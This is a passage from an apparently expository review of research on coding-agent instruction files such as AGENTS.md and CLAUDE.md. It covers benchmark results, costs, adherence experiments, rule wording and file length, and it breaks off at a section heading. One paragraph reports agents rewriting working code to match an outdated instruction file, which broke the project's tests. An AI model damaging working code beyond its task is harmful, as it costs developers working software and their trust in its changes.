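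All of these studies leave out private code, where much professional software is written. A bank's developers might write more about security than developers of a public web framework do. But they might also put those rules in a central file on each developer's machine, or enforce them with a scanner and write nothing. Researchers who could read the bank's repositories would still miss the central file. Instruction files in public projects could also omit rules that the projects have, because many projects already keep separate rules for human contributors and their maintainers may see no need to repeat them for agents.

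## Whether instruction files improve task success: the ETH Zurich benchmark

Architecture overviews, test commands and general advice take up much of the average instruction file, but that doesn't show that they help. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Raychev and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 438 programming tasks, with and without instruction files. The files made no clear difference to the resolve rate, the share of tasks in which the agent's change passes all the tests used for grading. But they made the work about a fifth more expensive.

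### How the benchmark works

Researchers often test coding agents on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from GitHub. The agent receives a description of one problem and the code as it stood before a developer fixed it. The agent then writes a fix, and the researchers run tests to check it.

The team, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. These tasks come from 11 popular Python projects, none of which had an instruction file. To test files that developers had written, the team built a second benchmark, CTXBENCH, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories. Each repository had a CLAUDE.md, an AGENTS.md or a similar file at its root. These files average 641 words and range from 24 to 2,003.

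Small projects often document their changes poorly. Some of the pull requests had no description, and most added no tests usable for grading. The researchers therefore had Codex filter 5,694 pull requests, write a detailed task description for each suitable one, and generate new tests. Each new test had to fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix. The researchers then inspected all 138 tasks by hand and loosened the tests in 25 of them. In one case they deleted a check for the exact wording of an error message, because a correct fix might word it differently.

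Each agent attempted each CTXBENCH task under three conditions: with no instruction file, with a file it had generated using its built-in command, and with the developers' file. On SWE-bench Lite, only the first two conditions were possible. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Coder.

### Resolve rates and costs

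| Model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated file | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, generated file | CTXBENCH, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 48.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

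Generated files lowered the average resolve rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on CTXBENCH. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could easily be due to chance. The p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if the files had no effect) were 0.87 and 0.37 for the generated files and 0.21 for the developers' files, all above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

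On CTXBENCH, the four agents made 552 attempts under each condition and solved the task in 329 with no file, 319 with a generated file and 342 with the developers' file. Qwen, the weakest of the four models, solved 11 more tasks with the developers' file than without one, while Sonnet 4.5 solved four fewer. Each agent tried each task only once per condition, so some of these differences probably come from random variation between runs. The data are consistent with developers' files having no effect, but also with a true gain of a few percentage points.

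Gloaguen and colleagues write in their introduction that developers' files outperform generated ones by 7%. This is a relative difference. The averages differ by 4.2 percentage points, which is about 7% of the generated files' 57.8%. The p-value for this comparison is 0.038, the only one of the four below 0.05, but making four comparisons raises the chance of getting one such value by luck. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.0125, and 0.038 would not pass. The evidence that developers write better files than agents do is therefore suggestive at best.

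The evidence on cost is stronger. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. The agents also took more steps, where a step is one action such as running a command or editing a file. With the developers' file, Sonnet 4.5's steps per task rose from 40.7 to 45.3, and its cost per task rose from $1.15 to $1.30.

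### The February version and the press

Many people know a harsher account of these results from the February 2026 version of the paper, which called the benchmark AGENTbench and claimed that instruction files tend to reduce success. The Decoder's *Context files for coding agents often don't help* repeated this claim about generated files, and InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* said in March 2026 that AGENTS.md files "may often hinder AI coding agents".

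In the current version, Gloaguen and colleagues still count a drop in five of the eight comparisons between generated files and no file, but they no longer treat these drops as evidence of harm. One of the five is a drop of only 0.1 percentage points, from 47.7% to 47.6% for GPT-5.1 mini.

The Decoder also reported that human-written files improved success by about four percentage points. The rise from 59.6% to 62.0% is 2.4 points, or 4% in relative terms, so the reporter probably mistook a relative figure for an absolute one.

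The team's advice has changed less than its claim of harm. According to InfoQ, the researchers recommended omitting generated files and limiting human-written ones to details that an agent can't infer, such as unusual build commands. The paper's current version recommends much the same.

### What agents did with the files

Gloaguen and colleagues examined the agents' commands and found that the agents generally used the tools that the files recommended, so the flat resolve rates can't be explained by agents simply ignoring the files. Agents ran uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and under 0.05.

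Part of this gap would exist anyway, because a project whose file mentions uv usually uses uv. Comparing runs with and without a file is better evidence, since the project stays the same. There too, agents with a file ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used the project's own tools more.

GPT-5.2 also wrote more reasoning text before acting on CTXBENCH tasks, 20% more with developers' files and 14% more with generated files. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the extra instructions make the task harder. For GPT-5.1 mini, however, developers' files added only 2%, so the effect may depend on the model.

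To see which parts of a generated file add to the cost, the researchers deleted one subject at a time and reran GPT-5.2. Removing the section on testing cut the average cost by 16% on SWE-bench Lite and by 21% on CTXBENCH, with no significant change in the resolve rate on either benchmark. More testing can still be useful, because it can reveal faults that the agent would otherwise miss.

Codebase overviews are presumably meant to help an agent find the right file, but they did poorly at this. Eight of the 12 developer-written instruction files include one, as do nearly all the files that Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen generated. The researchers counted the steps an agent took before it first touched any file that the developers had changed in their own fix. No agent got there in meaningfully fewer steps with an instruction file. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly more steps, partly because it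 ran commands to find and read the instruction file, sometimes more than once, although the harness had already put the text in its context.

Overviews may still be useful. When the researchers deleted the overview from the generated files, GPT-5.2's resolve rate on CTXBENCH fell from 68.1% to 62.3%, a difference of eight tasks that may be noise (p = 0.15). The rate barely changed on SWE-bench Lite. An overview could also help an agent understand how the parts of a program fit together without helping it find them any faster, and the step count would not measure that benefit.

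Gloaguen and colleagues think generated files fail to help because they mostly repeat what the repository already contains. To test this, they had the agents generate the files as before, then deleted the rest of the documentation, including every Markdown file, the example code and the `docs/` folder. They left Claude Code out of this test to save money. For the other agents, generated files raised the resolve rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

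The reversal makes sense because a developer who writes an AGENTS.md usually assumes that the README exists and avoids repeating it, whereas an agent that generates one copies the useful parts of the README into the new file. The gain is small, about the same as the improvement from developers' files, which the team couldn't distinguish from chance. Still, it could explain why some developers are convinced that a generated file helped them. They may work on projects with so little documentation that almost any description of the code is new information.

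The evidence did not support several other explanations for the flat results. Results were no better or worse with longer files than with shorter ones. When a stronger model wrote the files for GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen, their results improved by 2% on SWE-bench Lite but worsened by 3% on CTXBENCH. The models performed about the same on tasks from before and after their training cutoff, so memorized solutions probably don't explain the flat results.

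Models have seen a great deal of Python in training and may already handle its usual tools so well that an instruction file adds little. The team suggests repeating the experiment with less common languages. All four models date from 2025, and a more capable one might need an overview even less.

### Why one team found faster runs

The results in Lulla, Zhang and colleagues' *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) seem to contradict the rise in cost. They ran Codex on 124 pull requests from 10 repositories, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without it, and kept everything else the same. With the file, the median time per task fell from 98.57 seconds to 70.34 (28.64%), and the median amount of text the model generated fell from 2,925 tokens to 2,440 (16.58%).

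Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the changes were correct. They inspected 50 tasks to rule out empty or random edits, which shows that the agent attempted the tasks but not that it completed them correctly. An agent could save time by finding the right file sooner, or by running fewer tests and missing a mistake, and the study can't distinguish between the two.

The two teams also used different measures. Gloaguen and colleagues reported cost and steps, while Lulla and colleagues reported time and tokens. A harness resends the whole context to the model at each step, so most of the text the model processes is input. In Lulla and colleagues' runs with an AGENTS.md, the median input was about 120,000 tokens, roughly fifty times the output. The median input was 3.4% higher with the file than without it, but the difference was not significant. An agent can therefore write less and finish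 sooner without its cost falling by nearly as much.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 generated more reasoning with the developers' file in the ETH Zurich experiment, while a closely related model generated less text overall in Lulla and colleagues' experiment. The tasks or the files must also differ in some way.

Lulla and colleagues chose small tasks, with at most 100 changed lines in at most five files. They also kept only repositories with a single AGENTS.md, at the root, that covered conventions, architecture and a project description. Gloaguen and colleagues included any Python project with an instruction file at its root, tests and enough pull requests. Perhaps a file with good coverage saves time on a small change, where finding the right place to edit is a large part of the work. Lulla and colleagues similarly suggest that the file reduces the need to explore,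 but they had not yet analysed the agents' actions to check. The ETH Zurich results on overviews count against this explanation.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026), an independent researcher, tried to reconcile the two studies. He ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python repositories. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, each three times per condition. The three conditions were no guidance, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, and a set of reference pages that the agent could open when it wanted. He could grade 288 of the 291 completed runs.

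Khatri detected no gain in correctness. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without guidance and 55.6% with the AGENTS.md file, while Codex's pass rate fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. But he calculated that the experiment would have missed a 30-point effect almost half the time, and that he would have needed 120 to 200 tasks to detect a 10-point effect reliably. His result is therefore consistent with the larger study but adds little evidence for its findings.

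Khatri's results on running time are more useful, because they suggest how a file could make an agent faster or slower. One of his repositories, opshin, has an AGENTS.md with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average attempt time fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066. On another repository, whose tests run quickly, the runs with guidance were slower. Khatri noticed this pattern only after the fact and in just five tasks, so it still needs to be tested.

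It does fit the ETH Zurich results, though. There, the section on testing was among the parts that made runs more expensive, because agents that read about tests ran more of them. In opshin's case the instruction was to avoid the slow tests, and the agent ran fewer. If agents act on what they read, an instruction file will save time when it leads them to avoid slow work and add time when it leads them to do more. Whether instruction files make agents faster would then depend on the instructions, and one set of repositories could easily show an average speedup while another shows a slowdown.

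Khatri prefers other explanations, which are weaker. He suggests that the savings in Lulla and colleagues' study come from the mechanics of adding text to the prompt, but adding text should increase the number of tokens. He also points out that a task can be borderline for one agent and trivial or hopeless for another, as he observed in 6 of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted. This matters when designing such experiments, because a file can only change the outcome of a task that the agent might either pass or fail. But it doesn't reconcile the two studies well. Khatri describes the ETH Zurich team as testing only Claude agents, when they also tested Codex and Qwen Code. And Lulla and colleagues never measured correctness, so there was no disagreement about correctness to explain.

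### Missing knowledge and missing skill

Khatri also examined tasks in which the agent narrowly failed, and concluded that agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the repository. In one task, the agent built a whole compiler optimisation but introduced a bug. An AGENTS.md could have prevented this only by describing the bug itself.

Another of Khatri's examples is less clear. The developers of Firebase's Python library wanted login tokens refreshed before they expired, and the agent instead waited for a request to fail before trying again. Khatri classes this as a wrong choice of pattern. But a developer could have written "refresh tokens before they expire" in the instruction file in half a minute, and a colleague on the project might have known it without asking. The actual AGENTS.md did not improve the results. Codex failed every run, and Claude Code passed two of three attempts without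 guidance and one of three with the file. Khatri acknowledges that he did not test whether a file containing that one sentence would have helped.

Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested agents on tasks that require Next.js 16 features too new to appear in the models' training data. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that an agent without documentation passed 53% of the tasks. When the documentation was made available as a skill, the pass rate stayed at 53%, because in 56% of cases the agent never loaded it.

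Adding an instruction in AGENTS.md to use the skill raised the pass rate to 79%. Finally, the engineer replaced the skill with an index in AGENTS.md that listed only where to find each page of the documentation, and added an instruction to prefer these pages over what the model had learned in training. With the index, the agent passed every task.

Vercel makes Next.js and wants agents to use it well. The engineer doesn't name the model or give the number of tasks. The pass rates of 53%, 79% and 100% fit a suite of 19 tasks, although the 56% of cases without the skill doesn't. If there were 19 tasks, each would be worth about five points, and the rise from 53% to 100% would be nine tasks. The engineer also tuned the approach over several rounds, and a reader can't tell how much of the perfect score comes from that. Still, an improvement from about half the tasks to all of them is too large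 to dismiss as luck, and it makes sense that a model does better with documentation for features it has never seen.

Vercel's result is compatible with the ETH Zurich experiment, as The Decoder also concluded. Vercel's baseline agent had no documentation, much like the runs in which Gloaguen and colleagues had deleted all documentation except the instruction file. In both cases the file supplied information that the agent could not get elsewhere in the repository. The gain in Vercel's test was much larger, probably because all of its tasks depended on the missing knowledge.

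The wording of an instruction also mattered. When the engineer wrote that the agent must use the skill, the agent read the documentation first and sometimes overlooked the project itself. In one task it wrote the new page correctly but missed a change that the project's settings required. When told to explore the project first, the agent got both right.

Next.js has since made such a file the default. From version 16.2, the command that creates a new project adds an AGENTS.md that directs agents to the documentation bundled with the framework. Next.js thus supplies part of the team's own instruction file, under the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know", and the development server restores that text if somebody removes it.

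It's harder to say which of the team's own rules are worth keeping. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) summarises an experiment in which randomly chosen rules did about as well as rules people had selected, which suggests that careful selection helps very little. The only rules that improved performance on their own were explicit prohibitions. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which presents a method for improving rules automatically, suggests that the choice of rules does matter. With the resulting rules, GPT-5 mini passed 46% of the tasks on one benchmark, compared with 31% with human-written rules, and used nearly 40% fewer tokens. But those rules were optimised to pass tests, and may not be the rules a team wants its colleagues to follow.

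### Helpfulness and adherence

In these experiments, a file is helpful if the agent solves more tasks or uses less time and money. Adherence means that the agent follows the file's instructions, but following them doesn't guarantee that the file helps. In the ETH Zurich experiment, agents used the tools that the files named and ran more tests, yet they didn't solve significantly more tasks.

A test score can miss the value of an instruction file, as the library's booking website shows. Suppose one agent fixes the login bug without reading the library's AGENTS.md. It changes the `readers` table, which another team owns, and leaves in a `print()` that writes each card number to the log. A second agent reads the file, leaves the table alone, pads the numbers in `accounts/` and logs nothing private. Readers can log in again after either fix, so the tests pass and the resolve rate is the same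 for both agents, although the library's developers would reject the first change and accept the second.

Following the instruction file can even lower an agent's score. The ban on changing the table rules out the simplest fix, so an agent that obeys it has to find a harder one. If that agent makes a mistake in the padding, it fails the tests that the other agent passed by breaking the rule. The instruction file would then appear harmful in the benchmark results, even though the ban had worked as intended.

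Following a project's conventions is particularly unlikely to raise an agent's score on CTXBENCH. Gloaguen and colleagues asked for tests that any correct solution would pass, and told the agent writing them not to depend on variable names or internal functions. This makes the benchmark fair to agents that solve a problem in an unexpected way, but it also means that an agent loses nothing by ignoring the project's naming rules or preferred functions. The detailed task descriptions may further reduce the need for an instruction file. When the team rewrote SWE-bench descriptions in the same style, GPT-5.2's resolve rate without any file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%. An instruction file may help more when a developer gives much less detail, such as "fix the login bug".

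This argument could become an excuse for never testing instruction files. The ETH Zurich experiment is a fair test of whether an architecture overview helps agents find code faster, and the overview did not help. A rule about logging needs a different test, in which a person or program checks the log lines.

Researchers have begun to build tests of that kind. *SWE-NFI* (2026) introduces 92 rules that a program can check, 25 of them on coding style. The rules cover qualities such as maintainability and security that ordinary tests don't. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) distinguishes whether an agent can solve an issue, which SWE-bench measures, from whether it avoids known kinds of mistakes. The study of real commits discussed later measures adherence to the instructions in projects' own files.

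The makers of coding agents recommend instruction files mainly for expectations that tests don't capture, such as conventions and corrections that developers keep repeating. The Next.js team adds that agents often fail to notice when they should look something up, so the information should already be in their context. Gloaguen and colleagues largely agree about conventions, and they recommend files for specific practices that the README doesn't cover. Their disagreement with the makers is mostly about the built-in commands that generate a file and fill it with descriptions of the code. The researchers have better evidence on this point, at least for projects that already have documentation.

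A file that states conventions wouldn't have to achieve much to justify its price. The developers' files added about 15 cents to the average task for Sonnet 4.5, or $1.50 over ten tasks. If a file prevented one mistake in those ten tasks that a developer would otherwise have spent five minutes correcting, it would pay for itself at most professional salaries. None of these experiments measured such corrections.

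## An experiment on file length, position and conflict

Common advice for getting agents to follow an instruction file is to keep it short, put the important rules first and remove contradictions. McMillan tested this advice in May 2026 in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. He ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with different versions of an instruction file and checked whether each of the 16,050 functions (named blocks of code) that the agents wrote or changed followed one rule. The file's length, the rule's position, the number of files and a contradicting instruction made no detectable difference to adherence. Adherence depended much more on the task, and it tended to fall as the agent wrote more code.

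### Why the rule was a meaningless comment

The rule required the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, because an internal code-audit system required it. McMillan chose this marker because a program can detect it with certainty, it applies to any coding task, and it is too simple for the agent to misunderstand. The marker also never appeared unprompted in any of the 1,669 functions from the sessions without an instruction file.

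Most real rules are harder to follow than the marker, which requires no judgement and, unlike the library's ban on changing the `readers` table, never interferes with the task. McMillan warns that the results may not apply to rules such as "always run the test suite before reporting completion".

The marker may have been harder to follow than it looks, though. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) quotes an old instruction from Claude Code's system prompt to "default to writing no comments". Anthropic doesn't specify which versions contained it. If McMillan's version did, the marker conflicted with the harness's instructions in every session, including those meant to be conflict-free.

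Most sessions used Sonnet 4.6 on a TypeScript starter project for Next.js websites. The five tasks were to add a page that reports whether the site is running, a button, a login system and an analytics dashboard, and to restructure the sidebar. The first two tasks needed about one function each, and the others needed 15 to 18. McMillan repeated a few conditions on Umami, a larger TypeScript project, and with two Opus models.

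### Four features of the file

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two CLAUDE.md files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
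| Contradicting instruction | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

All these figures come from Sonnet 4.6 on the starter project, with 50 sessions per condition. 67.7% appears three times because the same sessions are the baseline for the first three features. McMillan lengthened the file by adding text on the usual topics of real CLAUDE.md files. The contradicting instruction banned all comments inside functions except documentation. It was in AGENTS.md, which the main file imported.

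None of the differences was statistically significant, but a small effect could have gone undetected. McMillan therefore also calculated Bayes factors for length and conflict. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are if the feature has some effect with how probable they are if it has none. It was 0.096 for length and 0.053 for conflict, so the data were about 10 and 19 times as probable if the feature had no effect. These ratios depend on the effect size expected in advance, and under the other assumptions McMillan tried they ranged from about 5 to 50, which still favours no effect.

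The Bayes factor for length tests for a steady rise or fall between 25 and 500 lines, so it would miss a best length in the middle. It also can't be used to predict what happens in a file of 5,000 lines.

There was no such support for position or the number of files. McMillan only failed to find an effect, and a modest one may exist. He argues that the experiment rules out effects larger than about six percentage points, because the margin of error on the largest differences was 5.9 points. But that margin applies on either side of the observed difference. The marker was 5.9 points more common with the rule on line 2 than on line 250, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to almost 12 points. The same reasoning applies to the six-point drop when the project had CLAUDE.md files in subfolders. Putting the most important rule first has no downside for a developer and may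 help a little.

The agents left out the marker in about 36% of functions whether or not a second file contradicted the marker rule. The contradicting instruction was a general one about tidy code, while the marker rule was specific and came with a reason, so an agent could reasonably have treated the marker as an exception. Two equally specific rules might produce a different result, and Anthropic still advises developers to remove contradictions.

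Conflicts between an instruction file and the code can greatly affect what agents do. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examined projects whose AGENTS.md no longer matched the code. The agents' choices matched the existing code only 4.2% of the time. Adding one sentence on which source should prevail raised this to 91.4%. Without that sentence, Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Here the agents followed the file too faithfully, and the developers could have prevented most of the damage by stating which source took precedence.

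### Differences between tasks and within a session

The agents marked 71.3% of functions when they built the dashboard but only 45.1% when they restructured the sidebar, though the tasks involved similar numbers of functions. The sidebar was the only task that consisted mainly of changing existing code, and an agent that imitates the unmarked functions around it might leave the marker out. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and McMillan doesn't conclude that agents follow rules less reliably when they edit old code.

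The codebase and the model also made a difference. With the same instruction file, Sonnet 4.6 marked 56.7% of functions in Umami, 11 percentage points less than in the starter project. Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, marked 54.9% in the starter project, about 13 points less than Sonnet. Opus 4.7 marked 82.0%, but the comparison isn't fair because it ran on a newer version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings and sometimes asked a question instead of writing code.

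Adherence also fell during a session. On average, each additional function multiplied the odds of adherence by 0.944. The odds are the probability that the agent follows the rule divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 90% adherence means odds of 9 (0.90 / 0.10). After ten more functions, the odds would be about 5.1 (9 × 0.944¹⁰), or 83% adherence.

This calculation illustrates the average and does not forecast any particular session, because the trend varied widely between tasks. With the dashboard's own odds ratio of 0.831, the same ten steps would reduce adherence from 90% to 59%. The login system showed no detectable overall trend. Adherence also fell unevenly, dropping early in the session and partly recovering towards the end. Late in a session, the agents wrote more functions for pages and layouts, where adherence had been high throughout, and McMillan attributes the recovery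 to this shift. In the dashboard's component files, by contrast, adherence fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards.

McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so it needs confirmation in a new experiment. It also appeared in Umami and with Opus 4.6, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The cause is unknown. The agent may lose track of the rule as its context fills up, or the later functions may be of a kind that agents mark less often.

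Agents that left out the marker typically first did so at the fourth function. McMillan suggests that early omissions could point to a problem with how the agent picks up the instruction at the start. But an agent that skipped the marker at random in one function out of five would also make its first omission within four functions more often than not, so the early omissions don't need a separate explanation.

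In about a tenth of the sessions, the agent explicitly acknowledged the instruction, but 28% of the functions in those sessions still lacked the marker. After accounting for the task, McMillan detected no relationship between adherence and whether the code passed its tests.

For long sessions, McMillan recommends hooks that repeat the rule while the agent works, and automated checks afterwards. For this marker, a check could replace the instruction almost entirely. The program that scored the sessions already detects every function without a marker, so a hook could run it and have the agent add any missing markers. That wouldn't work for a rule that requires judgement, such as "Cache expensive operations".

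### Where the advice on short files comes from

Recommended limits on file length vary. Kyle (2025), in *Writing a good CLAUDE.md*, puts the consensus at under 300 lines and reports that his company HumanLayer's main file has fewer than 60. *Lesson 15*, a tutorial on AGENTS.md, recommends at most 150 lines. Anthropic recommends a limit of 200 and says that longer files "reduce adherence". McMillan found the lowest adherence with the shortest file, although the difference may be due to chance.

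The advice on position comes from research on much longer texts. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues showed that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of a long context, and worst when it was in the middle. In 2025, Hong and colleagues at Chroma, a database company, found that 18 newer models became less reliable as their input grew. Kyle writes that models favour instructions at either end of the prompt. Anthropic now says that earlier Claude models could favour instructions at the end of the context.

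These results may not apply to instruction files, which are short by comparison. McMillan's 250-line file was only two or three thousand tokens. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, five models recalled facts almost perfectly from texts of up to about 64,000 tokens. A model can also tell from a question what to look for, whereas nothing in a request to build a dashboard points to a rule about comments.

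The number of rules may matter more than the number of lines. Eliav also asked the models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules at once, such as words to include or avoid. Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. All five models were at or near zero by 80 rules. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because one broken rule fails the whole essay. A model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all of them in fewer than 2% of essays.

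McMillan's experiment did not test this kind of overload. He scored a single rule, and many lines in his longer files described the project or were irrelevant to the task. An agent in a real project might have to satisfy dozens of rules in one change, and even a small error rate for each would make a fully compliant change unlikely. Developers can reduce that risk by removing unnecessary rules, but probably not by just rewriting the same rules in fewer lines.

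Kyle gives another reason to remove irrelevant rules. He found that Claude Code wrapped CLAUDE.md in a note telling the model that the text "may or may not be relevant" to its task. He infers that the more irrelevant material a file contains, the more readily the model ignores the whole file. McMillan's longer files contained plenty of irrelevant material without a detectable loss. But the marker rule applied to every function, so it was always clearly relevant. The model might follow a rule less reliably if it applies only occasionally.

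Shortening a file can also remove rules the agent needs. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked individual instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that a file's instruction count more than triples over its lifetime. Maintainers rarely delete single instructions, and two-thirds of all removals happen in wholesale rewrites. Chakrabarti attributes this to maintainers forgetting why an instruction is there, which leaves them unable to tell whether it is safe to delete. Only 0.9% of the instructions included a reason.

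In a small test on 11 real projects, Chakrabarti compared versions of the same instruction files. With the original files, which had 111 instructions on average, agents satisfied 42.1% of the instructions that two AI judges checked. With the maintainers' own rewrites, which left 27 instructions, the figure was 37.5%. Some loss is expected, because an agent is unlikely to follow a rule that is no longer in the file. When a model pruned the originals using reasons reconstructed from the project's history, 92 instructions remained and adherence was 44.2%. When it pruned without those reasons, adherence was 37.6%.

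Chakrabarti proposes that maintainers record the reasons for rules in comments that the working agent never sees. Claude Code already allows this, since it removes HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before passing the file to the model. The library's developers could note in a comment which incident led to a rule, and a later maintainer could delete the rule once the cause was gone.

### Four ways to word the same rule

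McMillan used one wording throughout. Sharma notes that how a rule is worded changes how often agents follow it, and Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested this with nearly the same marker. They took 86 tasks from CTXBENCH, the ETH Zurich team's benchmark, and added a rule as the last line of each project's own instruction file. The rule required the comment `# @tracked` in every Python function that the agent added or changed. It came in four versions:

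- a direct instruction
- the same instruction with a reason, that an audit system uses the marker
- a condition, beginning "If you add or modify a Python function"
- a prohibition on adding or changing a function without the comment

Each of four combinations of harness and model attempted every task three times with each version, for a total of 4,128 sessions. A session counted as adherent only if every function had the marker, a stricter standard than McMillan's, which counted each function separately.

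| Harness and model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen Code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

With Sonnet 5, wording changed adherence by 54 points, far more than any difference between McMillan's layouts. In all three combinations where wording made a significant difference, agents followed the conditional version less often than the direct version or the version that gave a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook conditional instructions more easily because they first have to judge whether the condition applies, and advise developers to avoid conditional phrasing.

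A simpler possibility is that the word "every" accounts for much of the difference. The direct version and the version with a reason both refer to "every Python function", while the conditional and the prohibition refer to "a Python function". An agent that marked one function and forgot the rest would fail under all four versions, but only the first two stressed that every function counts. The researchers tested one sentence per style and acknowledge that a difference may come from the sentence itself. Their advice is still easy to follow.

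The low figures for the prohibition also don't show that prohibitions fail in general. "Never add a function without the comment" is a request to do something, phrased as a ban. The experiment did not include a rule that asks the agent to refrain from something, such as "do not push to `main`."

Adding a reason made no difference with Opus 5, lowered adherence by 22 points with Sonnet 5 and raised it by 14 with gpt-oss-120b. *Decision Context* (2026), a study of rules that agents learn from corrections, found that a one-sentence reason left results the same or slightly worse. Developers therefore can't count on a reason to make an agent follow a rule more often. But both experiments with the marker used a rule that always applied, so the agent never had to decide whether to make an exception. A reason may matter more for rules that have exceptions, such as Compass's warning about its full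 test suite.

A single marker is also a poor guide to the average rule. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports that adherence in real projects is strongly bimodal, high for some instructions and low for others.

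## Whether real commits follow the project's file

The `@tracked` experiments measured one artificial rule in sessions that researchers had set up. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues checked whether code that agents had written for real projects followed ordinary rules. They linked 621 versions of instruction files to 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 public repositories. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never.

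The team took instruction files from the *Agent READMEs* collection and commits from AIDev, keeping only commits that an account name or other clear metadata tied to an agent. They matched each commit with the version of the file in the repository at the time, so they never judged a commit against a rule added later.

### Explicit, actionable and observable

Voria and colleagues scored only instructions that met three criteria:

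- An explicit instruction states the rule directly. "Record errors with `log_event()`, not `print()`", from the library's AGENTS.md, passes. A code sample that happens to use `log_event()` fails, because the reader has to infer the rule from it.
- An actionable instruction describes something concrete that an agent can do while it changes the software. "Do not change the `readers` table" passes. "Security best practices are followed", which Sun and colleagues found in a real file, fails because it names no particular action.
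- An observable instruction leaves evidence in the finished work, so that somebody can check it without seeing the agent at work. The rule on `log_event()` passes. "Run the linter" is explicit and actionable but fails here, because a tidy file looks the same whether the agent ran the linter or got the style right the first time.

Compliance with some instructions is only partly observable. The library requires a test that fails without the fix, but the team's checking scripts only read files, so they could detect that a commit adds a test but not whether the test meets this requirement.

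The number of instructions shrank at every stage of the study:

| Stage | Instructions left | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate instructions | 14,902 | 100% |
| Explicit | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Also actionable | 8,726 | 58.6% |
| Also observable | 6,552 | 44.0% |
| With a working checking script | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| With at least one relevant commit | 2,053 | 13.8% |

A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, extracted the candidates and applied the criteria. The first author checked 84 of the file versions by hand and found that the model had missed almost nothing but had labeled too many instructions observable. In the author's judgment, only 27.7% of the instructions in those files met all three criteria. The true number of observable instructions is therefore probably closer to 4,000 than to 6,552, and some of the scripts must be checking instructions that a person would have excluded.

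The observability criterion removed commands far more often than conventions. It cut instructions on building and running the software from 767 to 189, but those on implementation details only from 3,738 to 3,279. Implementation details, testing and documentation together make up 76.6% of the observable instructions, so the results mostly concern what agents' code looks like and have little to do with how agents work.

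### How the team made the checking scripts

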